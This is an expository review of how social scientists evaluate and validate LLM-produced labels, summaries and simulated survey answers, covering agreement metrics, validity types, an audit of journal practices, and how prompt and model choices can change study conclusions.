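# Evaluating Language Model Outputs Across Different Tasks: Why No Standard Framework Exists, and the Attempts to Build One

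## What it means to evaluate a language model's output

A large language model (LLM) is a computer model trained on large amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. Social scientists now use LLMs for work that used to go to research assistants and survey panels, such as labelling posts, extracting figures from documents, summarising interviews and answering questionnaires in place of people. An output is what the model returns for one input, such as a label, a number, a summary or a survey answer. Evaluating outputs means finding out whether they are good enough for the study that relies on them.

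A researcher with 20,000 social media posts might want to know how many are offensive and whether the offensive ones attract more replies. She cannot read them all, but an LLM can label them in hours. The usual advice is to hand-code a sample and compare the LLM's labels with the human ones. *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research* (Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1,000 free-text responses. Three people and the LLM code 100 of them, and if the LLM is accurate enough, it codes the other 900 alone. The primer also describes a study of hateful language online in which researchers hand-coded roughly 3,000 posts before an LLM labeled the rest.

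This advice leaves much open, including what "high enough" means, and no widely accepted protocol settles these questions. *Tampering with Large Language Models* (Overton, Robison and Sheneman, 2025) found no standard framework that works across different tasks. More than a year later, *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026) still described the norms as emerging.

### Four kinds of task

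Part of the difficulty is that the tasks differ in whether a right answer exists at all.

Extraction is the easiest task to check. If a researcher asks a model for the date of a council meeting or the sum in a contract, anyone can look up the answer in the document.

In labelling tasks, the right answer depends on how the label is defined. Desai and her co-authors quote a published study's prompt that asked whether a post was offensive, to be answered with 1 or 0, but didn't define "offensive". Two careful people could answer differently without either making a mistake. So researchers write a codebook, have people code a sample by it, and use the results as reference labels, often called a gold standard. These labels contain errors too. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) point out in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that if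 human coders agree only moderately with one another, near-perfect agreement from an LLM is not a realistic target.

Summaries have no single right answer, since two good summaries of one interview may have almost no sentences in common. Researchers instead have human readers or a model judge (a language model prompted to score another model's output) score qualities such as coherence or faithfulness to the source. The same is true of any task with open-ended output. Overton and colleagues sort tasks partly by whether the output is open-ended. In their scheme, an LLM that picks from a fixed list of categories needs a different evaluation from one that invents the categories.

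The hardest case is the simulated participant, an LLM prompted to answer as a survey respondent or experimental subject would. Often there is no actual person behind the answer, so nobody can mark it right or wrong. Researchers can compare the simulated answers with data from real people, but they have to choose what to compare. In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) list several possible targets: the average answer, the spread of answers, the effect of a stimulus, and the attitudes of a subgroup or an individual. They think success on one is unlikely to imply success on the others. For example, a simulation could get the national average right while making people's answers far too similar.

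### Why the same prompt can give different outputs

An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Fang and colleagues compare this to a logistic regression with a huge number of possible outcomes.

Suppose that for a borderline post the model gives "1" (offensive) a probability of 0.55 and "0" a probability of 0.45. Software that draws at random from those probabilities will return "0" in about 45 runs out of 100. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the software allows, and at zero it should always choose the most likely token. Abdurahman and colleagues note that outputs can still vary at zero, partly because of how computers split the arithmetic across processors. They cite one study in which ChatGPT gave nearly the same labels a day apart, but another in which every model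 tested was inconsistent even at its least variable settings.

They recommend running the task several times and reporting the variation, or fixing the random seed where the software allows it. Setting the temperature to zero helps less than it seems to, because the model would label the borderline post "1" nearly every time and hide that the choice was almost even.

### Scoring labels against human coders

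Suppose human coders read 100 of the posts and label 10 offensive. Model A labels none of the 100 offensive. It matches the human coders on 90 posts, so its accuracy, the share of labels that match the reference labels, is 90%, even though it is useless for a study of offensive posts.

Other measures show this. Recall is the share of offensive posts that the model flags, here 0 out of 10. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are offensive according to the reference labels. Model A flags nothing, so its precision is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. In terms of counts, F1 is twice the correct flags divided by the sum of twice the correct flags, the false alarms, and the misses, which for Model A is 0 / (0 + 0 + 10) = 0.

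Cohen's kappa takes a different route and asks how far agreement exceeds what two coders would reach by chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, gives the formula:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, 0.90. P_e is the agreement to expect if each coder handed out labels at random but in their usual proportions. The human coders call 10% of posts offensive and Model A calls 0% offensive, so:

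- chance that both say "offensive": 0.10 × 0 = 0
- chance that both say "not offensive": 0.90 × 1.00 = 0.90
- P_e = 0 + 0.90 = 0.90
- κ = (0.90 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0

Now add Model B, which flags 12 posts and is right about 8 of them. It has 4 false alarms and 2 misses.

| | Model A (flags none) | Model B (flags 12, 8 correctly) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 94% |
| Precision | undefined | 0.67 |
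| Recall | 0 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.69 |

On accuracy the two models look almost the same. The rarer the category, the worse this gets.

When nearly every item falls into one category, kappa can be low even though the coders agree on almost everything, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that draws on social media commentary, reports kappas as low as 0.000 in subsets where one of two annotators chose the dominant category every time. The paper attributes this to the paradox and points to Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently and stayed high. That may well be fair for its data, where the annotators judged most items correct. But AC1 would give Model A a misleadingly high score. With two categories, it sets chance agreement at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of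 posts that the two coders call offensive. Here π is 0.05, so chance agreement is 0.095 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89, even though the model found no offensive posts. A researcher who cares about the rare category needs to report recall for that category, whichever coefficient she uses.

Correlation can also make scores on a scale seem to agree more than they do. In a worked example from Fang and colleagues, an LLM and human experts rate how specific students' study goals are, from 0 to 2. On ten conversations, the LLM matches the experts three times and scores one point too high the other seven. The correlation is still about 0.69, because it measures whether scores rise and fall together, not whether they are consistently too high. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. Here that is 1 −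 0.7/0.9, or about 0.22.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement of the same thing gives the same result. With LLMs there are several things to repeat. The researcher can run the same prompt again, try another model, or reword the prompt while keeping its meaning; *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) calls stability under rewording inter-prompt reliability. She should also check whether her human coders agree with each other. (Overton's group, whose protocol is named TaMPER, uses "precision" for reliability, which has nothing to do with the precision in the table above.)

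A reliable measurement can still measure the wrong thing. The concept researchers intend to measure is called the construct, and construct validity is the degree to which the measurement captures it. In the study-goals example, the LLM's written reasons showed that it gave credit for goals being measurable and actionable as well as specific. Running it again would probably have produced the same mistake.

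Nobody can observe offensiveness directly, so validity has to rest on several sorts of evidence. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, set out seven, which they take from measurement theory in the social sciences. Applied to the offensive posts, they might look like this:

| Type of validity | Question | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible? | Read a random sample |
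| Content | Do they cover every relevant part of the concept? | See whether slurs, threats and mockery all register |
| Convergent | Do they agree with an accepted measurement? | Compare with trained coders' labels |
| Discriminant | Do they separate the concept from its neighbours? | Try angry posts that insult nobody |
| Predictive | Do they predict outside events that should go with the concept? | See whether flagged posts draw more user complaints |
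| Hypothesis | Do they bear out what researchers already know about the concept? | Test a well-established finding with the new labels |
| Consequential | What happens if people act on them? | Ask whose posts a platform would remove |

Agreement with human coders is only one row of the table, and some would leave it out. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, counts such agreement as reliability, because an LLM can reach the human label through a surface feature that merely tends to accompany the construct. He cites a study in which ChatGPT and human raters judged romantic attraction from transcripts of speed dates. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.21 to 0.35, but with whether the daters exchanged contact details at only about 0.12. Both had mistaken negative wording for rejection. Pita and Wallach's group disagree less than it sounds, since Wallach's group requires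 the comparison to be with an already validated measurement. If the human labels have not been validated, a match shows little more than that two coders are consistent.

Where the errors fall also matters. Random errors mostly make a relationship harder to detect, while systematic errors can produce a false one. Pita describes a test of four LLMs on 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For ten of the nineteen codes, the errors were associated with characteristics of the people interviewed. For low educational ambition, they were large enough to reverse the sign of a relationship. A conventional classifier trained on the same codes had biased errors on just one of the nineteen, so the task was not the cause. An overall F1 or kappa would not reveal this bias, and the researcher who wants to compare replies to offensive and inoffensive posts should worry more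 about it than about a few points of accuracy.

### A good model and a valid measurement

A model's test results usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are used to compare models in general, so the model with the best results may not be the best one for the researcher's purpose. Even general comparisons can mislead, for instance through contamination, when test items appear in a model's training data and inflate its score.

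The larger problem is that a benchmark measures the model on the benchmark's items, and she needs to know how it performs on these posts, under this definition, with this prompt. Argyle and colleagues call success with LLMs "non-transitive", meaning that doing well at one task does not establish that a model will do well at another, even one that looks similar. In a test that Abdurahman and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 scored an F1 of 0.59 on sentiment in Hausa, and the newer, larger GPT-4 models did worse, scoring as low as 0.40. Both generations are old now, but a newer model's general reputation doesn't guarantee that it will do well on a particular task either. Wallach and colleagues hold that researchers must recheck the validity of any measuring instrument in each new context.

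The researcher can sometimes rely on earlier validation instead of running a new check. Abdurahman and colleagues allow this when the model has not changed and others have tested it thoroughly on similar material, though they expect few cases to qualify for now. To validate her labels, she needs to show only that her model does this task well enough, not that it is the best one available.

### Five decisions

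A standard protocol for work like hers would have to settle five things.

1. What the study measures. Is swearing between friends offensive? The definition has to be in the study even if it stays out of the prompt, because, as Desai and colleagues report, detailed definitions in a prompt sometimes make an LLM perform worse.

2. How the researcher produces the outputs. This covers the model version, the prompt, the settings and the number of runs, and also how she turns free text into a label and what she does when the model refuses to answer. Refusals are easy to overlook. If a content filter blocks the most offensive posts and she drops them, her count comes out too low.

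3. How she scores them. She needs reference labels, a metric that suits the task, and a pass mark. Conventional scales would call Model B's kappa of 0.69 "substantial", but James notes that their cut-offs are not universally accepted. Fang and colleagues advise setting the target beforehand, according to what the labels are for, and computing the final score on posts that played no part in choosing the prompt.

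4. How she states the uncertainty. Model B's recall of 0.80 rests on ten offensive posts, and a 95% confidence interval for it runs from roughly 0.49 to 0.94. Coding more posts would narrow it. She also has to say what the remaining errors do to her finding about replies, which is a separate calculation.

5. What she reports. At a minimum, other people need the exact model, the date, the settings and the full prompt to repeat the work. To judge it they also need the definition, the reference labels with the human coders' agreement, and an account of what she discarded.

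## How studies in eight leading journals validated their measurements

To see how researchers make these decisions, Desai and colleagues searched eight leading social science journals for every paper that used an LLM as a measuring instrument. They downloaded 2,143 articles published from 2022 to September 2025, with appendices, from five of the journals: *PNAS* (psychology papers only), *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Political Analysis*, the *American Political Science Review* and the *American Journal of Political Science*. They searched the other three, all sociology journals, through the journals' websites.

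A search for keywords such as "LLM", "GPT" and "Claude" cut the 2,143 articles to about 250. Two coders then selected the papers that prompted an LLM for a number or category describing a social concept, such as sentiment. They excluded most studies of the models themselves, such as tests for cognitive biases. That left 27 papers, all from 2023 or later, with 50 measurement tasks in total.

The LLM labelled or scored data in 47 of the 50 tasks and simulated survey respondents in the other three. Seventeen tasks were part of the main analysis of a social science question. Another 21 came from papers that tested how well an LLM does a social science task, which affects how to interpret the validation figures below.

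### Concepts without definitions

In 29 tasks, from 13 papers, the researchers gave the LLM only a word or short phrase for the concept. In seven tasks, they gave it a dictionary-style definition. In only four did they give it a detailed definition that stated what counts as the concept and what doesn't.

Desai's group took these three grades from *What is a protest anyway?* (Halterman and Keith, 2025), which compares four codebooks for recording protests. Under the codebook of ACLED, a widely used dataset on political violence and protest, a protest needs at least three participants, and they must not be violent. The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, sets no minimum size for a protest and includes violent ones. A news sentence about angry youths smashing shop windows could therefore get different labels under different codebooks.

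A researcher who types only "protest" into the prompt doesn't know which definition the LLM is applying, if any. Human coders would probably have asked her whether strikes count. The LLM instead returns a plausible label, which Halterman and Keith call silent failure. In their simulations, using a more accurate LLM did not remove the resulting bias, because the definition it applied was still incomplete.

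The figure of 29 probably overstates the problem, though. One of the audit's examples, the prompt about offensive posts from the previous section, comes from *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* (Rathje, Mirea and colleagues, 2024). The prompt doesn't define "offensive", but the article defines it as insults, threats and untargeted profanity.

### What the papers reported about their instruments

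Most papers gave the prompt and named the model. Far fewer explained what happened after the model replied.

| Detail reported | Papers (of 27) | Tasks (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 26 | 48 |
| Prompt | 22 | 45 |
| Settings such as temperature | 11 | 26 |
| Treatment of refusals and unusable answers | 10 | 21 |
| How a reply became a number or category | 4 | 6 |

The first row makes the studies' validation look better than it was. Authors who used commercial models often gave only a product name such as "ChatGPT", which has covered many different models. Studies justified their prompts by following the instructions given to human coders, citing earlier work or trying a few alternatives. These justifications give little assurance that a prompt will work on a new task, since small changes in wording can change the results.

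Researchers also handled refusals differently. Rathje and colleagues ran GPT-4 through a Microsoft service and dropped the texts that the service's content filter blocked. Another team ran the model repeatedly until it produced a number. Dropping refusals does not always distort a study. One audited paper found that it made no difference to the overall results, and another found that the model tended to refuse texts with no clear signal to measure. But readers can judge this only if a paper reports how refusals were handled. For 29 tasks the papers did not, although some of those tasks may have had no refusals to report.

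### Tasks with no reported validation

Six papers reported no validation for a total of eight tasks. One of these tasks filtered data, two served to check another method, and five produced measurements for the main analysis. If those five belong to the 17 main-analysis tasks counted earlier, about three in ten of the tasks that mattered most for a substantive finding had no reported validation. The overall rate is lower, at eight in fifty, because it includes papers that set out to test an LLM, which could hardly skip validation.

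Other studies validated only some of their tasks. In one study of misinformation, an LLM labelled headlines for four concepts, and the researchers checked only the most central one. Desai and colleagues suspect that this reflects priorities more than a lack of methods. Whatever the reason, it is risky, because a good score on one concept is weak evidence that the model labelled the other three accurately. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, GPT-4 repeated 27 annotation tasks from 11 social science datasets, and its performance varied significantly even between tasks on the same dataset.

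### When agreement with reference labels misleads

Convergent validity was by far the most common check. The audit reports it for 39 tasks in the text but 38 in a chart caption, and the team's released coding data should show which is right. Researchers compared the LLM's output with human data in 30 tasks and with the output of another computational method in 16 (some tasks had both).

One problem is sample size. In one study, people labeled only 50 of 68,000 posts. The low count matters more than the low proportion, because sampling error depends mainly on how many posts people label and hardly at all on how many they leave unlabeled. If the LLM matched the human labels on 45 of the 50 posts, a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 79% to 96%. If 5% of posts belonged to the category of interest, a random sample of 50 would contain two or three examples on average,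 and about one in thirteen such samples would contain none.

Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) validated their measurements much better in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*. They used GPT-4o to label 62,118 Facebook posts from partisan US accounts for solidarity with the account's own side and hostility to the other, and two people independently labelled 3,000 of the posts. GPT-4o found solidarity in about 7% of posts, so a random sample of 3,000 would contain roughly 200 examples of it.

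The macro F1 for solidarity was 0.79, but this is the average of the F1 for posts with solidarity and the F1 for posts without it. Most posts are without solidarity, and these are easier to classify. If the F1 for these posts was 0.97, the F1 for posts with solidarity was only 0.61.

The human labels may be poor too. Five papers did not report coder agreement for a total of six tasks, and others reported only low or moderate agreement. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in language-technology research, after examining 2,667 human annotation tasks in 1,603 papers. Authors often left out how they trained annotators, how they settled disagreements and how high agreement was, especially when the labels served to evaluate a model.

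High agreement among coders can be hard to interpret. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) discusses a codebook that sorts statements about European Council summits into claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and plain description. The original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, but independent coders working from the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled on conventions that were left out of the codebook, so an LLM given only the codebook would lack them too.

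When an LLM disagrees with such labels, the model, the codebook or the labels may therefore be wrong. Tai and Li propose reading five to ten of the disputed texts for each common type of disagreement and checking which label the written rules support. Researchers then revise the codebook only where the rules are unclear, and test the revision on texts they have not yet used. In two published codebooks, such revisions reduced the errors they targeted.

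Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, question whether human labels deserve priority at all. They took 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 LLMs and three human coders label them with the same codebooks. The recent LLMs agreed with the humans about as often as the humans agreed with each other, and disagreements tended to fall on the same texts. Clarifying a vague codebook raised agreement among the humans and between humans and LLMs. They conclude that quality alone gives little empirical reason to prefer careful human coding.

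That conclusion seems too strong. The three coders were the paper's authors, and they worked mostly from codebooks they had compiled, with an LLM's help, from descriptions in the original articles. They also avoided discussing difficult cases, so that they would have no more information than the LLMs. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes the training that may explain the gap between 0.78 and 0.43 in Tai and Li's example. The main results did hold up on three studies with more detailed original codebooks. But agreement rates can't rule out biased errors like those in the refugee interviews. The evidence does support the narrower point that a mismatch with one human label may reflect an ambiguous text rather than an error by the LLM.

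For eight tasks, researchers compared the LLM's output with that of an off-the-shelf tool such as LIWC, which scores a text by counting words from fixed lists. In six of the eight, they had not checked that the tool worked on their own material, whereas researchers in the audit who had built or customised their own tool consistently validated it first. Rathje and colleagues found that, on 213 news headlines, word-counting tools correlated with human ratings of sentiment and emotion at only 0.22 to 0.30, compared with 0.56 to 0.77 for three GPT models. An LLM whose ratings closely matched people's would therefore score poorly against such a tool. LIWC's developers did not necessarily design it to match annotators' ratings.

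Finally, researchers most often summarised the comparison with percent agreement or a measure of association such as Pearson's correlation, neither of which corrects for chance. Rathje and colleagues' article contains a real counterpart to Model A in the previous section. They had GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo look for six moral themes in 16,123 Reddit comments. Because they reported both accuracy and F1, readers can see that accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.98 for every theme, but GPT-4 Turbo's F1 for proportionality (roughly, people getting what they deserve) was 0.13.

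### What further checks would add

Of the 42 tasks with some validation, 28 had only one type. At most four of the 42 lacked a comparison with an existing measurement, so at least 24 of the 28 relied on that comparison alone. Pita takes a stricter view and counts agreement with human coders as evidence of reliability rather than validity. By that standard, many of these tasks have no evidence of validity.

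Desai and colleagues use an invented study to illustrate the alternatives. Survey respondents describe their neighbourhood in their own words, and an LLM labels each description by how safe the respondent feels. For the convergent check, the researchers label a representative sample themselves and compute a chance-corrected score for agreement with the LLM.

The LLM might still be measuring general dislike of the neighbourhood. People who dislike their neighbourhood often feel unsafe there too, so the LLM's labels would match the researchers' on most answers anyway. A discriminant check would use answers that are negative about the neighbourhood but express no fear, such as complaints about litter or noise. If the LLM labels many of these "unsafe", it is measuring dislike rather than fear.

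A content check starts from the researchers' definition of the concept. Safety, for example, might mean only crime, or it might also include traffic and missing pavements. If only a few respondents mention traffic, an LLM that misses it can still score well overall, so the researchers would have to check those answers separately.

They could run a predictive check by testing whether the labels correlate with something outside the survey, such as working street lamps. They could run a hypothesis check by testing whether perceived safety is related to social cohesion as theory predicts. An LLM that measured general dislike instead of perceived safety might pass both checks, since people may also dislike badly lit streets or unfriendly neighbours for reasons other than fear. The hypothesis check is also circular if the study set out to test the link between safety and cohesion.

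The face validity check takes the least effort. The researchers check whether the distribution of labels is plausible. For example, if nearly everyone in a quiet suburb is labeled as frightened, someone may have reversed the scale.

The discriminant and content checks look like the best additions for this study because they target errors that a random sample can easily miss. They may need only a few dozen well-chosen answers.

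In their audit, Desai and colleagues recommend combining several types of check and improving the human labels. They advise researchers to write a formal codebook, train their coders, collect more than one label per text, report chance-corrected agreement and discuss disagreements. Tai and Li's example suggests that coders should also add whatever they settle in discussion to the codebook, because otherwise neither an LLM nor another team can follow it. Desai and colleagues also urge researchers to label some of the texts themselves, which makes them work out what the concept covers. They call on journals to require a definition, a full description of the instrument and an account of the validation. Reporting checklists now attempt part of this.

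### How far the audit's findings reach

The audit covers only 27 papers, and the sample is uneven. *PNAS* published 13 of the papers, which account for 28 of the tasks. A single paper contributed ten tasks, a fifth of the total, so one team's habits could change a percentage substantially. Where the audit gives both, the count of papers is a useful check on the count of tasks.

All the results come from five of the eight journals. The other three, all in sociology, had published 382 papers, of which 39 matched the keywords and none qualified, so the audit has no evidence on how sociologists validate LLM measurements. The team searched these three through the journals' own search pages, which, unlike the downloads, may not have covered appendices, so it could have missed a few papers.

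Validation in less prominent journals could be better or worse than in the leading ones. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) includes a review of 93 papers on LLM annotation in computational social science. A large fraction recommended automated annotation without rigorous validation, and only eight argued against using LLMs. These recommendations don't show what applied researchers went on to do, but they make it unlikely that the leading journals are unusually lax.

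The coding of the papers is a weaker point of the audit. One author and a research assistant each coded about half of them, and the author then reviewed the assistant's work. The audit reports no agreement score, although it criticises other studies for omitting one. Such scores can be low even for experienced readers. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues had people record what papers reported about their annotators, the agreement between them was only 0.585 (alpha).

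Some of the audit's classifications are also debatable. Its example of a discriminant check is a search for the validation data in an LLM's training text, which other researchers would call a contamination test. Its example of a predictive check compares simulated survey answers with the LLM's own explanations of them, which are hardly an external outcome. Another coder might have classified these checks differently and reached different counts for the rarer types of validity. The eight tasks with no reported validation are less open to interpretation, although researchers may have run checks for some of them without reporting them.

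## How the choice of model and prompt changes a study's findings

Labelling experiments suggest that the simplest standard protocol, in which everyone uses the same model and prompt template, would fail. The best prompt differs by task and by model, and a change in wording that barely affects accuracy can still change a study's conclusions.

### From a reworded prompt to a different conclusion

Suppose the researcher with the social media posts compares 1,000 posts about politics with 1,000 about sport, and 100 posts in each group are offensive by her definition. With prompt A, the LLM finds 80 of those 100 in each group and also wrongly flags 18 harmless posts per group. Prompt B words the question slightly differently, which leads the LLM to count friendly swearing, common among sports fans, as offensive. It then wrongly flags 54 harmless sports posts instead of 18, while the other counts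 stay the same.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Politics posts flagged | 98 | 98 |
| Sports posts flagged | 98 | 134 |
| Accuracy over all 2,000 posts | 96.2% | 94.4% |
| Logistic regression coefficient for sport | 0 | 0.35 |
| p-value | 1 | 0.01 |

Prompt B lowers accuracy by less than two points, but it produces a statistically significant difference between two groups that do not differ. If she had written only prompt B, she would have little reason to doubt the result.

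Real prompts have changed labels much more than this. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*, Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) had three models label toxic comments, the sentiment of film reviews, the stance of one tweet towards another, and the framing of headlines about gun violence. They varied whether the prompt included definitions, whether it asked for a label or a numerical score, whether it asked for an explanation, and whether its wording was full or shortened. This produced 16 prompts (8 for sentiment, which had no definitions) and 362,928 labels. ChatGPT called about 20% of the film reviews neutral when the prompt did not ask for an explanation and 54% when it did, compared with 18% in the human labels. The models date from 2023, and current ones may be less sensitive to the prompt.

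When the labels change, so do the estimates based on them. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) reanalyzes a published experiment on argumentative writing in science, using eight LLMs in place of the human scorers. The estimated treatment effect ranged from 0.11 with Llama-3.1-8B to 0.22 with Gemma-3-27B.

Baumann and colleagues, in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the conclusion itself changes. They gave 37 labelling tasks with existing human labels to 18 LLMs, using five to seven prompts per task. They set up 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression on the human labels and on the LLM's labels, and checked whether the two results matched in statistical significance and direction.

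Labels from GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where human labels showed none. In the cases where human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. The overall risk is the average of the error rates for the two kinds of case, or (26 + 32 + 4) / 2 = 31%. For the smallest model it was 50%, hardly better than the 53% for random labels. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the correct finding of a significant effect, the estimated size was within 10% of the human-label estimate only 2.7% of the time.

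High accuracy did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, the risk of a wrong conclusion was 50% despite a weighted F1 of 0.93 (an average across categories that gives common ones more weight).

The 31% figure has two weaknesses. First, it depends on the human labels being correct. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed, but about a dozen tasks had only one label per text, so they could not check those tasks for disagreement. Some of the errors attributed to the LLMs may therefore be human errors. Second, the measure counts a move from p = 0.049 to p = 0.051 as a changed conclusion. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold but remained frequent far from it, so borderline cases do not explain them all.

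### Why no single prompt suits every task

No prompt design worked best for every model and task in Atreja and colleagues' experiment, so a protocol could not prescribe one best prompt for all of them. Asking for an explanation lowered ChatGPT's accuracy on sentiment from 46% to 36%, but raised PaLM 2's from 50% to 56%. It also raised ChatGPT's accuracy on the stance of tweets. Including definitions in the prompt raised ChatGPT's accuracy on news headlines from 53% to 68%, but cut PaLM 2's share of usable answers on the same headlines from 40% to under 1%.

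Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, found something similar with two small open models. Stricter instructions about the output format helped both models extract data. But when he added a set of generic rules to a task that required answers citing supplied documents, one model went from passing 26 of 30 cases to passing 9. The figures are imprecise with only 30 cases per task, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance.

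A social science protocol would almost certainly require definitions. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, gave small open models three real codebooks, covering protests in the United States, political violence in Pakistan and party manifestos. Without training on labelled examples, the two models they tested fully reached weighted F1 scores of at most 0.65 on protests, 0.57 on violence and 0.21 on manifestos, which have 142 categories.

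They then removed parts of the Pakistan codebook to see which ones mattered. This generally lowered the score of one model, Mistral-7B. But once most of the other material was gone, the model did better with the category names alone than with the names and their definitions. The full codebook still beat the names alone, so this result doesn't show that definitions hurt when the rest of the codebook is included.

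This is probably because the models relied on the category names. When Halterman and Keith swapped the names, so that "riot" might appear beside another category's definition, both models followed the definitions less well. In the manifesto task, Mistral-7B labelled a sentence supporting education funding as pro-welfare, although the codebook excludes education from the welfare category. This error is most likely when a researcher's definition differs from everyday usage, which is also when the definition is most needed.

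Reorganising the protest codebook into uniform headings also raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.51 to 0.65, but the same change to the manifesto codebook made almost no difference. Further training on human-labelled examples helped far more on the Pakistan data, raising Mistral-7B's score from 0.53 to 0.82. But that training requires thousands of labelled texts, and many researchers use LLMs to avoid labelling by hand.

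Stronger models seem to make better use of detailed rules. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified a vague codebook, several recent models agreed with human coders at an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64, close to the 0.64 among the humans, but Mistral-7B and another 7-billion-parameter model got worse. A rule such as "always include a detailed codebook" would therefore be bad advice for some models.

The effect of prompt wording also depends on what the labels measure. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* reports much smaller differences between equivalent prompts on a misinformation dataset whose labels are based on fact-checks. A protocol tested mainly on factual tasks would therefore underestimate how much wording matters for concepts such as offensiveness.

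### Errors that repeated runs do not remove

Running a prompt several times is cheap, so it is tempting to treat stable results as sound ones. Suppose that 10% of the posts are offensive and the researcher runs each of two wordings four times. The share flagged as offensive comes out like this:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wording | 11% | 13% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
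| Second wording | 8% | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

The differences along each row are random error, which averaging reduces. The first wording also overcounts by two points every time, and averaging does not reduce this systematic error. If single runs vary around 12% with a standard deviation of 1 point, the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 1/√100 = 0.1 points. Her 95% confidence interval would run from 11.8% to 12.2%, and the true value lies well outside it. More runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

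Averaging the results from the two wordings gives 10.5%, which is closer to the true figure because one wording overcounts and the other undercounts. If both overcounted, averaging would help much less.

*When Stability Fails* (2026) reports the same pattern in a biological task, where models had to pick and rank 20 genes from a list. Two prompts with nearly the same meaning could each give highly stable results, but for some models the two sets of genes barely overlapped.

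Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, offers a way to measure these sources of error separately. The researcher crosses texts, prompts, models and repeated runs in a small pilot, then estimates how much each contributes to the variance of the final average. Leaving out the interactions between them, the formula is roughly:

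variance = (text variance / N) + (prompt variance / V) + (model variance / M) + (run variance / NVMR)

Here N is the number of texts, V the number of prompts, M the number of models and R the number of runs. Raising R shrinks only the last term, which is usually tiny already because its denominator is large. Labelling more texts doesn't shrink the prompt and model terms. A conventional confidence interval leaves out those two terms, so as texts are added it narrows around a value that may be wrong. In simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two model answers is better, conventional 95% intervals contained the target value only 78% of the time at 2,000 comparisons, and more often at 100.

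The largest source of error differs from study to study. When three models rated the safety of 141 chatbot responses, differences between the models' average ratings accounted for 44% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 17%. Prompt wording and repeated runs each contributed less than 0.5%. On a multiple-choice test, prompt wording contributed only 2.7%, but Messing had excluded a fifth prompt that didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, which caused many answers to be cut off. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%.

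Messing left that prompt out because his method allows only variants that keep the task and answer format the same. By this standard, Atreja and colleagues' request for an explanation is a different procedure rather than a different wording, and a researcher should compare the two versions instead of averaging them. The method also measures only reliability, so it can show that two models disagree but not which one is right.

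### Honest error and choosing the result

The problems described so far can arise even when a researcher uses only one reasonable setup. A researcher can also try many setups and report the one that gives the result she wants. This resembles p-hacking, where a researcher tries different analyses until one is statistically significant, except that changing the setup changes the data instead of the analysis. Researchers have the same freedom when they use LLMs to simulate survey respondents.

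Baumann and colleagues measure accidental error and deliberate misuse separately. A setup picked at random has a 31% chance of leading to a wrong conclusion. For deliberate misuse, they check whether at least one of the setups they tested gives a chosen wrong answer. With all 18 models available, they could produce a significant effect for 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. They could hide 98% of the real effects and reverse 68% of them.

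These figures partly reflect the number of attempts. Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 setups, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, there would be a 99% chance of at least one. A reviewer would probably accept the seven best models without question, yet even with only those, a false positive was possible for about 70% of the hypotheses with no real effect.

Baumann and colleagues also report that their statistical model accounts for only 15% of the variation in errors, and that the type of prompt explains less than 1% of that share. The choice of prompt still matters, because two prompts of the same type could lead to different conclusions. The types compared were broad, such as prompts with and without examples, or brief and detailed ones, and none was reliably safe.

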